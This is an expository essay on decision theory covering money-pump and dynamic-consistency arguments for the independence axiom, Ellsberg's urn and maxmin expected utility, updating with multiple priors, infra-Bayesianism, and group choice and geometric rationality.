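- Unexploitability: an agent that knows what offers are coming doesn't pay for something it could have kept by walking away.
- Continuity of preference: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. This leaves room for the fee.
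- Separability: whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach.
- Possibility: an agent could face this series of offers.
- Preferential invulnerability: if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. It therefore doesn't matter if no seller ever turns up.

These premises rule out an outright reversal like the contestant's, but not an agent that prefers A to B and is indifferent once both come with the same chance of C. To exclude that agent, Gustafsson makes A slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to B, but prefers B to it once both are mixed with C. This step requires completeness, transitivity and the condition that worsening one possible prize makes a lottery worse. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected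 Utility Theory* concedes that the versions of independence strong enough for expected utility need notably stronger assumptions.

Allais's two choices also need a separate money pump, because they don't show how the agent ranks the options that remain when the other 89 tickets are gone. Suppose the agent gets the 11% chance of £1 million if a coin lands heads, and the 89/10/1 gamble if it lands tails. After the toss, a seller will charge 2p to exchange the 11% chance for the 10% chance of £5 million, or the gamble for the certain million. The agent will accept in either case.

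Before the toss, however, the agent's chances are the same with or without these swaps: 50% for £1 million, 5% for £5 million and 45% for nothing. It therefore pays a penny in advance to avoid the swaps, which would cost it 2p. The only extra premise is that the agent prefers to pay less for the same chances, which Buchak's theory accepts.

### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without any sellers or fees. His theorem is about behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or something uncertain happens, and end in consequences. A decision rule names at least one acceptable option at every choice. A forum summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, which Hammond called very good, sets out three main premises:

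- Every tree: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree with the given consequences.
- Consequences only: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape.
- Same choice in a subtree: what is acceptable at a choice is what would be acceptable if the tree began there.

The argument for independence uses two decision trees. Suppose the agent picks A over B. In the first tree, the agent faces this choice with probability p and otherwise gets C. By the subtree premise it still picks A, so the tree gives it A with probability p and otherwise C. In the second tree, the agent chooses directly between that lottery and the one with B in place of A. The agent can achieve the same two lotteries in both trees, so by the premise about consequences it must end up with the same one. It therefore prefers the lottery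 with A, as independence requires.

The subtree premise is separability, and the premise about consequences requires the agent to act along the way as it would have planned at the outset. Independence requires both. A naive or sophisticated contestant takes the million after getting through, but would pick the one-in-three chance of $3 million if she chose between the two lotteries directly, so the shape of the tree affects what she gets. A contestant who sticks to her plan gets the one-in-three chance in both trees, but she violates the subtree premise, because she takes the coin toss after the first stage and would take the million if someone offered her only the choice between those two prizes.

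The theorem also excludes cyclic preferences and preferential gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and picks A when offered all three. If it must instead either take B or move on to a choice between A and C, it can't end up with A, because it would choose C over A. Yet the same three outcomes are achievable. Similarly, the graduate who doesn't rank accountancy against music would never take the badly paid accountancy job with all three jobs on offer. But if she first turns down the well-paid accountancy job, she finds either the badly paid one or the music job acceptable.

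A commenter on the forum summary pointed out that the theorem is only about how we can describe the agent's behaviour. An agent that behaves as if it had a complete ranking needn't have one in mind when it deliberates.

The first three premises don't yield a utility function, because the agent that puts survival first satisfies all of them. Hammond adds continuity, meaning that a small change in the odds never makes an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable. This excludes absolute priorities, and all four premises hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility. A fifth premise, with some technical conditions, extends the result to unknown probabilities. It requires that a state of the world affects the agent's choices only if it affects what the agent gets.

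The theorem applies only to branches that have some chance of occurring. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond later used infinitely small probabilities to deal with branches whose ordinary probability is zero, and obtained a lexicographic form of expected utility.

Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defends the focus on decision trees by noting that people can usually change their minds, which is obscured when a whole plan is treated as a single choice. He also thinks critics underestimate what can count as a "consequence", which can include regret or the way a decision was reached.

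But a broad notion of consequences makes the premise about every tree harder to accept. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* notes that the argument needs trees where the same outcome occurs in several places. The outcome "a million, having turned down a coin toss" can't occur in a tree without a coin toss. If outcomes include that much history, many of the trees Hammond needs are impossible.

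### Turning down the million

Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* distinguished naive and sophisticated agents from resolute ones, which choose the best whole plan and then carry it out. A resolute contestant plans to take the coin toss, gets through, and turns down the million. She does not pay the seller who charges a dollar to stay away, because she knows she will decline his later offer.

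The obvious objection is that a rational person would not refuse something she prefers when she is free to take it, and the contestant prefers the million when she turns it down. David Gauthier answers that following the plan is better than what the agent would have faced without it. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. Once the contestant is through, the alternative to the coin toss is a certain million, and she no longer faces the two-in-three chance she wanted to avoid.

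She could instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she actually wants the coin toss later. But if she has to replace her preferences to escape the pump, this is hardly a defence of the ones she had. Gustafsson counts such an escape as a victory for money-pump arguments.

Or she could bind herself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. This adds an option that wasn't in the original decision tree, and a seller can charge for it. If binding herself costs more than the fee for being left alone, she is no better off than before.

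*On The Independence Axiom* replies differently, arguing that a resolute agent's preferences are about whole trajectories and do not change along the way. On this view the contestant never prefers the million at the second stage, because she still prefers the trajectory that leads through the coin toss. The essay's example, an agent that maximises the growth of its wealth, is a poor choice. As one commenter pointed out, an agent that satisfies independence also sticks to its plans, so the essay needed a case where reconsidering would favour a change of plan but the agent carries on anyway.

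### Risks already borne

In 1989, Mark Machina described an agent that can carry out its plan without acting against its preferences. After the first stage, the agent still takes into account the one-in-three risk of getting nothing, even though that risk has passed. It therefore still compares a two-in-three chance of $1 million with a one-in-three chance of $3 million, and still prefers the second, so it takes the coin toss willingly.

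The mother in his example does the same. She counts the toss that Ben has already lost, so she doesn't want another. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the usual reply, that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. If so, the example is no reason to count risks that are over.

This answer is right about the mother but is harder to apply to the contestant, who cares only about money. If the contestant regards a million that follows a risk as a different outcome from a million that doesn't, she no longer violates independence. If she regards them as the same, she needs some other reason to let a past risk affect her choice. A meal affects what we want to eat next because it leaves us full, but the first stage of the game leaves the contestant as rich as she was before.

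Machina's agent also has to decide how far back to count past risks. Everyone has faced many risks since birth, and two people with the same wealth and options may choose differently because one counts the risks since this morning and the other counts those since last year.

Even so, the resolute contestant and Machina's agent are better off than the sophisticated contestant in one respect. Turning down a million for a coin toss that could win three million is a mistake only to someone who looks at the two prizes afresh, whereas the sophisticated contestant has lost a dollar by any standard, including her own.

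One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* thought this distinction unimportant, since an agent that passes up what it now prefers also forgoes money. But the resolute contestant wins $1.5 million on average, against $1 million for the alternative. She gives up certainty, which she valued for its own sake only when it was available.

### Caring about branches that did not occur

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an informal post, objects to the separability premise on behalf of updateless agents. Unlike a resolute agent, which keeps a plan it made, an updateless agent follows the plan that would have been best from the beginning, even if it never made a plan. It learns from what it sees but still gives weight to branches it now knows didn't occur.

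Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, came to it partly through doubts about the independence axiom. Earlier that year he had argued that the axiom fails when an agent doesn't know which of several copies of itself it is. All the copies exist, and an agent might want them to have different things, as a parent might want one child to play the piano and the other the violin. The usual argument for independence doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that only one branch of a lottery will happen and so the branches can't affect each other's value. Commenting on Dai's argument, Vladimir Nesov extended it to other kinds of uncertainty.

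In 2022, Scott Garrabrant drew the much stronger conclusion that expected utility maximisation is a mistake. His reason was that every argument he knew for it assumes that when we observe something, we stop caring about the worlds where we would have observed something else.

This is a fair description of Hammond's argument and Gustafsson's. It also fits an argument that avoids sequences of choices. In a 2012 post, Benja Fallenstein imagined a genie that picks a complete plan for every situation at once. Fallenstein argued that if one result of an experiment would make an action look better than it does now, and the other result would make it look no worse, the genie should already think better of the action. But the contestant disagrees about how her options will look after the first stage. If the risk of failing still counts, getting through doesn't make the million any more attractive.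 Saying that it does assumes she has stopped caring about the branch where she failed.

But Garrabrant's point doesn't show that an updateless agent should violate independence. In a thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $Z, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin comes up tails.

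An agent that considers only what can still happen refuses, however big the prize was, because it would simply lose $100. An updateless agent compares whole policies from before the toss. Refusing is worth nothing. Paying gives an even chance of winning Z or losing $100. If the agent values every dollar equally and maximises expected utility, it pays when

½Z − ½·100 > 0, so when Z > 100.

A risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² gives the better result only a quarter of the weight. It pays when

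−100 + ¼(Z + 100) > 0, so when Z > 300.

With a prize of $250, the policy of paying is worth $75 to the first agent and −$12.50 to the second, so only the first pays. Both are updateless, and the first agent's ranking of policies satisfies independence. Being updateless removes a reason to accept independence but gives no reason to reject it. Wei Dai's own theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, with a note that this was a placeholder.

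### When free information is unwelcome

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility. In the first section's example, the agent chooses between an umbrella and nothing, with a 50% chance of rain, and each option is worth 5 on average. If the agent sees an accurate forecast first, it gets 6 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, for an average of 8. With a useless forecast, it would still average 5.

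The general proof is short. After each possible observation s, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without looking, so its best act is at least as good as that one. Averaging over the observations gives

Σ P(s)·max EU(a | s) ≥ max EU(a),

where each maximum is over the available acts a. Several conditions lie behind this. The agent updates its probabilities in the standard way, and each observation tells it which one of a fixed list of possibilities is true. Looking doesn't change the payoffs, and every act remains available afterwards.

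Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that an agent that breaks independence can prefer not to receive free information. Suppose the contestant may choose her prize either before the first stage or after it. If she waits, she learns at no cost whether she got through. At the outset she prefers the coin toss, but a sophisticated contestant knows that she will take the million if she waits. So she chooses the coin toss before the first stage, and would pay to avoid having to wait.

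According to an informal argument from 2026, planning in advance removes both this problem and sure losses. No journal has reviewed the argument, but its proofs are short enough to check.

An agent can avoid sure losses by ranking all the whole plans in a finite tree that it foresees, then carrying out one that ranks at the top. This works if the agent always ranks a dominated plan below the plans that dominate it. No available plan then dominates the chosen one, because a plan that did would rank higher. Refusing every offer is one of the available plans, so no series of offers in the tree can leave the agent worse off in every state than if it had refused them all.

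The proof is correct, but not every agent meets its conditions. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² does. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome doesn't, because it is indifferent between two plans with the same worst outcome even if one is better everywhere else. An agent with cyclic preferences may have no most-preferred plan, in which case it would have to discard the dominated plans and choose among the rest in some other way.

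The argument that information can't make this agent worse off is even simpler. When an observation is coming, the agent can choose among policies that specify an action for each possible result. Some of these policies specify the same action whatever the result, so the agent can still do anything it could have done without the information, and adding options can't lower the value of the best one. This argument is also correct, provided that the value of a policy doesn't depend on what else is available, as it does for an agent that feels regret. The resolute contestant, for example, can safely learn whether she got through, because she will take the coin toss anyway.

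Both proofs assume that the agent knows which choices she will face. Suppose the resolute contestant pays a dollar to change her prize from the million to the coin toss and gets through. The seller then unexpectedly offers to change it back for another dollar. Her plan doesn't cover this offer. If she considers it afresh, she accepts and has lost two dollars. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed utility function would never have made both trades, although this isn't a money pump in the strict sense, since the contestant didn't foresee the second offer. She can avoid the loss by asking what she would have planned if she had known about the offer. To do this, she has to remember the risks she has run, as Machina's agent does.

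The result about sure losses also holds for an agent that ranks plans by almost any strange formula, as long as it always ranks a dominating plan above the plan it dominates. So the proof shows that the resolute agent avoids sure losses, but leaves open whether its attitude to risk makes sense.

### Giving up completeness instead

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that people who find expected utility too strict usually relax the wrong axiom. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* begins with the common proposal to drop independence, which would permit the choices in Allais's example and similar choices with unknown probabilities. According to the *Editors note* published with a reply, Seidenfeld tried to show that dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence over a sequence of choices. He preferred to drop ordering, the assumption that the agent can rank all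 its options.

The examples of the graduate and the contestant support his claim about the drawback. The graduate avoids dominated plans by remembering what she has turned down, and she uses that memory only when her preferences leave the choice open. The contestant's preferences do settle her choice, but they change. Before the first stage she prefers the plan of taking the coin toss, and after it she prefers the million. She therefore has to pay the seller, refuse something she prefers, or keep counting a risk that has passed.

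Hammond's theorem excludes both women, so it gives Seidenfeld less support than one might expect. McClennen, who published a comment on Seidenfeld's article, would say that a resolute agent never ends up with the incoherent sequence. That is true, but giving up completeness is still the smaller sacrifice, because the graduate gets the same protection without acting against a preference.

Keeping independence but leaving some options unranked doesn't give the contestant what she wants, however. If she ranked neither of Allais's pairs, she could take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second, but she could also do the reverse. Her choices would be permissible because she had no preference either way, whereas the person Allais described is sure that the certain million is better.

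## An agent with several probability distributions

The contestant and the investor knew all their odds in advance, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes. The theorem doesn't cover bets whose odds are unknown, such as a bet on an election or a bent coin. An agent can satisfy all four axioms whenever it knows the probabilities and violate independence only when it doesn't know them.

Economists state independence for unknown probabilities in a setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed in 1963. In this setting, an act gives the agent a lottery with known probabilities in each possible state of the world. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state, and independence then applies to acts as it did to lotteries.

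### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. The agent first chooses between winning £100 if the ball is red and winning £100 if it is black. It then chooses between winning £100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning £100 if it is black or yellow.

Most people pick red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second. No single probability for black fits both answers. Preferring red to black implies that black's probability is below 1/3, while preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow implies that it is above 1/3, since both of those bets win on yellow. Changing the utility of money doesn't remove the conflict, because every bet pays either £100 or nothing.

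The two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays, which is nothing in the first and £100 in the second. Within each choice, yellow pays the same whichever bet the agent takes, so independence doesn't allow it to affect the answer. But it does affect which bets have known odds:

| The agent wins on | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
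| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose an agent treats every proportion of black to yellow as possible and scores each bet by its lowest expected utility across those proportions. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, the scores are the numbers in the middle column, and the agent makes both of the usual choices. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility.

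Milder rules give the same answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of Ellsberg's, which averages the worst case with the agent's best estimate. If the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally likely, and the agent gives it half the weight, black scores 1/6 and red-or-yellow scores 1/2. Each scores lower than the alternative bet with known odds. Another rule averages the worst case with the best case, and produces the usual choices if the best case gets less than half the weight.

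An agent that follows the pure worst-case rule, like one that looks only at the worst outcome, can be indifferent between a plan and another that dominates it. For example, a bet that wins on red or black scores 1/3, the same as a bet on red alone, because there may be no black balls. This defect disappears if the agent rules out the extremes, for instance because it knows the urn contains at least one ball of each colour.

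### The axioms for worst-case evaluation

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which axioms describe such agents. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same six. Four are familiar or undemanding: completeness and transitivity (which they count as one axiom), continuity, a condition that an act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state, and a condition that the agent isn't indifferent between everything. The other two replace independence:

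- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, at the same probability, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. A "sure outcome" here is an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent finds two acts equally good, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

An uncertainty-averse agent likes hedges. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow both score 0. An even mixture of the two gives the agent a 50% chance of £100 if the ball is black and the same chance if it is yellow. This mixture wins with probability 1/3 however many balls are black, so it scores 1/3. Preferring the mixture violates full independence. Since the agent is indifferent between black and yellow, it should remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with yellow. But mixing black with yellow scores 1/3, while mixing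 yellow with itself is just a bet on yellow and scores 0.

A sure outcome can't work as a hedge, because it is the same in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler also think that people can picture a mixture with a sure outcome more easily than other mixtures, and that such a mixture is therefore less likely to reverse their preferences.

Their theorem is that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions such that it finds f at least as good as g exactly when

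min Σ P(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ min Σ P(s)·u(g(s)),

where each minimum is over the distributions P in C, and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s. The set is closed and convex, so it includes every average of its members. The agent's preferences determine it uniquely, and they determine u except for its zero and unit. If C has only one member, the agent maximises expected utility.

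The proof builds C from the agent's choices. Certainty-independence is ordinary independence when applied to sure outcomes, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies u. Every act is as good as some sure outcome, whose utility becomes the act's score. Certainty-independence then implies that adding a constant to an act's utility in every state adds the same constant to its score, and that doubling the utilities doubles the score. Uncertainty aversion implies that a mixture of acts scores at least the average of their scores. A standard result about convex sets shows that any score with these properties is the lowest of a family of weighted averages of the act's utilities, and the weights are the probabilities in C.

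So this agent also has a representation theorem. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the axioms also support Abraham Wald's rule for statisticians, which the cautious agent with the umbrella followed in the first section. For Wald's rule, C contains every distribution the statistician considers possible.

But the hedge depends on timing. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow, and the coin lands on the side for black before anyone draws a ball. The agent now holds a plain bet on black, which scores 0. Like Machina's mother, it would pay to toss again unless it takes into account the toss it has already made.

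### Hearing that the ball is not yellow

New information can cause the same trouble. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) turns Ellsberg's two choices into a two-stage problem. In one version, the agent wins if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black.

With a prize of £100, planning to bet on black gives the agent a bet on black-or-yellow, which scores 2/3. Planning to bet on red gives it a bet on red-or-yellow, which scores 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black, but then it learns that the ball isn't yellow. The natural way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. If there are no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If all sixty non-red balls are black, the probability of red is 30/90, or 1/3. The worst case is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent now prefers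 red.

The agent prefers black because exactly sixty balls are black or yellow. Once yellow is ruled out, a bet on black alone has unknown odds.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein use examples like this to argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. The versions below change the colours and stakes to match the urn above, and assume that the agent values every pound equally.

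Suppose the agent can have the bet on red-or-yellow for free, or pay £1 to enter the two-stage problem. If it doesn't foresee its change of mind, it pays, plans to bet on black, and then bets on red. It ends up with the bet on red-or-yellow that it could have had for free, so it is £1 worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

If it does foresee the change, it would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. If it hears, it will end up with a bet on red-or-yellow, worth about £33 to it, instead of one on black-or-yellow, worth about £67. It would therefore pay almost £33 not to hear. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who refused to look at data for such a reason should be embarrassed. They reject the comparison with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes, because the smoker can't reason away his craving, whereas the agent could change the way of thinking about uncertainty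 that causes its problem.

A resolute agent avoids both losses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that it lets sunk costs affect its choices. Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing at first, but the agent can buy an extra £100 prize on yellow. It buys the prize if the fee is below about £33, and then plans to bet on black. At a higher fee it buys nothing and plans to bet on red. Suppose it then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The bets on red and black are the same whether or not it paid the fee, but it bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't.

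"Sunk cost" is a slightly unfair description, because the fee plays no part in the final choice. The agent would also bet on black if it had received the yellow prize as a gift. It cares about what it would have won in a case that didn't happen, which violates separability, as the resolute contestant did when she turned down the million.

### Two ways to keep the plan

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed preventing the change of mind by requiring the set of distributions to be rectangular. This means that if the agent takes the probability of each piece of news from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities given that news from another, the combination is also in the set. The agent can then work out the worst case one stage at a time and get the same answer as if it had considered the whole plan at once.

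The set for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular. If there are no black balls, the chance of hearing "not yellow" is 1/3. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Combining them gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but every distribution in the set gives it 1/3.

Adding all the missing combinations would make the set rectangular. The probability of red would then range from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that thirty of the ninety balls are red. The agent would plan to bet on red and would stick to that plan. But a bet on black-or-yellow would score 0 and a bet on red-or-yellow 1/3, so the agent would no longer make the second of Ellsberg's choices.

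The other option is to apply the theory only to news that causes no trouble. For example, if the news is whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives "not red" a probability of 2/3. According to *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, a later paper on the same problem, Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events on which the agent updates, because otherwise the agent would have become an expected utility maximiser. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that the news Epstein and Schneider leave out is ordinary. This is a fair complaint about a general theory of rational choice, but less so about a model of, say, an investor who knows which figures will be published each month.

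Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and change how the agent updates. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions. Which ones it updates depends on its preferences, the news, and the choice it faces, including the plan it made. If it planned to bet on black, it can drop every distribution that gives black a probability below 1/6. After it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining distributions give red and black each a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The two bets tie, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. If it drops slightly more distributions, it strictly prefers black. If yellow had paid nothing and the agent had planned to bet on red, it would have kept the whole set.

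This works for any news that has some chance of arriving. But two agents who start with the same set of distributions and hear the same news can end up disagreeing about the range of probabilities for red, only because they had different prizes on yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this extraordinary. They cite Aumann's remark that we can sensibly ask an expert about probabilities but not about what our tastes should be. For beliefs to be worth asking about, they should change only in response to facts. They also note that the rule offers the agent no guidance, because the agent has to find the best plan before it knows how to update, and it could then follow that plan without updating at all.

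Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) give another rule, which depends only on what can still happen and doesn't make the agent change its preferences. But under this rule the agent may care when it learns something, even if the timing makes no difference to what it can do.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel came to worst-case evaluation from learning theory, and introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of online posts in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which fully describes its environment's behaviour. The usual theorems about its performance assume that one of these hypotheses is true. But if the environment contains the agent itself, or other agents as complicated as it is, the agent can't compute any hypothesis that fully describes the environment.

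An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe one part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose the agent reads a stream of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the others follow a pattern too complicated for it to compute. Every distribution it can compute may be wrong about the stream, but the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0 contains the true one. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, as if an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, were choosing the environment.

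Their main formal addition is a way of remembering what the agent has ruled out. Each member of the set is a pair (m, b), where m assigns a weight to each outcome and b is a number that is zero or more. The weights need not add up to one. If f(x) is the utility of outcome x, the agent's score is

min (Σ m(x)·f(x) + b),

where the minimum is over all the pairs. When the agent learns that some outcomes are impossible, it removes their weight from m and adds to b the expected utility they would have contributed. It then rescales everything, which doesn't affect its ranking.

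In Ellsberg's urn, let β be the probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − β. Suppose yellow would have paid £100. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the agent has weights of 1/3 on red and β on black, and a constant b of 2/3 − β. A bet on red scores 1/3 + 2/3 − β = 1 − β, which is 1/3 at worst. A bet on black scores β + 2/3 − β = 2/3. The agent therefore bets on black, as planned. If yellow would have paid nothing, b is zero. Red then scores 1/3 and black scores 0 at worst, so the agent bets on red, again as planned.

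The agent never changes its mind, and it doesn't have to discard any distributions or distort the probability of red. But it has to know what it would have received if the ball had been yellow. Infra-Bayesianism therefore has the feature that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to in Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. Kosoy and Appel openly accept this, and an infra-Bayesian agent is a kind of updateless agent.

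They also use the worst case to handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis can allow either prediction and assign the agent an infinite reward if its choice proves the prediction wrong. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so only correct predictions count. The worst case is then a fortune for taking the closed box alone and the smaller sum for taking both, so the agent takes only the closed box.

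If the true environment is in the set, the agent's actual expected utility is at least its score, because the score is the lowest expected utility over the set. Kosoy and Appel also want an agent that doesn't know which of several partial descriptions is true to learn to do almost as well as if it had known the true one and played for the worst case that description allows. Guaranteeing this requires further conditions, for instance that no early mistake does permanent damage.

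These guarantees are minimums. An agent whose only correct hypothesis is about every second digit has no guarantee about bets on the other digits. If a hypothesis leaves too much open, the worst case may be equally bad for every policy, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Whether one prior is required

An agent could avoid all these difficulties by choosing a single distribution. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, argue that this can be less rational than keeping several, because the evidence may not justify any particular choice.

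Gilboa and colleagues compare two coins. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger hands you the other, and you know nothing about it. Someone who must give each side a single probability will say 50% for both coins, but only the figure for your own coin rests on evidence. A Bayesian can reply that 50% is still the natural figure for the stranger's coin, since nothing distinguishes its two sides. Gilboa and colleagues accept this for coins and urns but think that most real problems aren't symmetrical. Nobody would say that war has a 50% chance of breaking out just because it either will or won't. We know too much about war to treat the two cases alike, but past wars are too different from one another to give us a reliable frequency.

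Adding more detail to the model doesn't help. Economists often imagine a complete list of possible worlds, with descriptions that cover everything the agent might ever learn. Those descriptions already include any evidence that could justify a probability, so the agent needs a probability from before it had the evidence.

The axioms of expected utility theory also do not make a prior reasonable. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes' rule correctly and concludes that his professors can't recognise his talent. He may satisfy every axiom and still be deluded.

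This is a strong case against requiring a single prior, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. But it doesn't yet justify judging each act by its worst prior. Gilboa and colleagues see two ways to proceed. The agent can keep complete preferences and weaken independence, as in maxmin expected utility. Or it can follow Truman Bewley, who proposed in 1986 that an agent should prefer one act to another only if every distribution in its set favours it. Bewley's agent gives up completeness, like the graduate, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exempt his approach from their criticism. Its preferences don't reverse in Ellsberg's urn, because it ranks neither red against black nor black-or-yellow against red-or-yellow, either before or after the news.

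Gilboa and colleagues also answer the money pump argument. In their view, an agent that falls for a money pump has used the wrong model, because it treated a temporary holding as a final outcome. That may excuse the agent that paid £1 to enter the two-stage problem and then switched to red, but it doesn't excuse the agent that pays to avoid the news, because that agent understood the whole problem and foresaw each step.

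Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the preference for known odds as a habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more than we do or can influence the result, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unclear odds. People then do the same with an urn that nobody has rigged. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this caution belongs in a model with an opponent and shouldn't be treated as a taste. The formula fits both interpretations, because an agent that maximises its worst case behaves exactly as if it had an opponent.

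Both sides appeal to reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone has explained the analysis. Gilboa and colleagues report that many people still prefer known odds after hearing the argument for independence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein want them to hear about the refused information and the yellow prize as well. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, had people choose before and after a signal about a three-colour urn. Most of those who were averse to unknown odds either departed from their plans or let their choices depend on cases that the signal had ruled out, while most of those who were neutral did neither. The results confirm that the conflict occurs in practice, but they don't show who would stand by their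 choices once someone had pointed it out.

The criticisms of the worst-case agent all concern what it does when it learns something partway through. If it makes one decision and learns nothing relevant before the outcome, it has no plan to abandon or news to avoid, and Gilboa and colleagues' argument is strongest. If it expects to learn more, it has to choose its whole plan in advance and let prizes it can no longer win affect what it does. An agent with a single prior never has to do this. But if two single-prior agents put the chance of war at 20% and 60%, with no more reason for one figure than for the other, one may build a shelter and the other not, and neither can use the evidence to defend its choice.

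## Groups that act as one agent: a couple and a market

A group can violate the axioms even when every member satisfies them. Suppose two people must choose together between two outcomes. The first outcome gives one person a utility of 1 and the other 0, and the second reverses these utilities. If they choose the first outcome with probability p, their expected utilities are p and 1 − p.

One fair rule is to maximise the product of the two expected utilities, p(1 − p). Either outcome for certain scores 0, a 30:70 lottery scores 0.21, and a fair coin toss scores 0.25, the maximum. The couple therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either outcome, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

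The pair violates independence. The two outcomes tie, but mixing each half and half with the second outcome gives scores of 0.25 and 0.

### Tossing a coin for a gift

The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 against a famous argument for utilitarianism. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, somebody can give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a coin for it. If it doesn't matter which of them gets the good, the toss can't lead to a better result than handing it over. Many people still prefer the toss because it gives both of them a chance.

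The mother who tosses a coin for a treat has the same preference. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses why she shouldn't toss again once the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would be unfair. If she tosses a second time only if the first toss favours Abbie, Ben's overall chance is three quarters and Abbie's is one quarter. The product rule also ranks a single toss higher, as long as she applies it to her whole plan. Tossing once scores 0.25, and the plan with the second toss scores ¾ × ¼ = 0.1875.

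Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference by supposing that a half-chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Under the product rule, each person can value a half-chance at exactly half, and the preference for the toss comes entirely from how the group combines their utilities.

### Two kinds of average

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has built a theory of rational choice, which he calls geometric rationality, around rules of this kind. A geometric average multiplies numbers together and takes a root, so the geometric average of 2 and 8 is √16 = 4. Garrabrant's agent has several utility functions, U₁ to Uₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one. It scores a lottery L by

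(Σ L(x)·U₁(x))^w₁ × … × (Σ L(x)·Uₙ(x))^wₙ.

The agent takes the expected value of each utility function, and then the weighted geometric average of the results. The utility functions might belong to different people or represent one person's different concerns. If there is only one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

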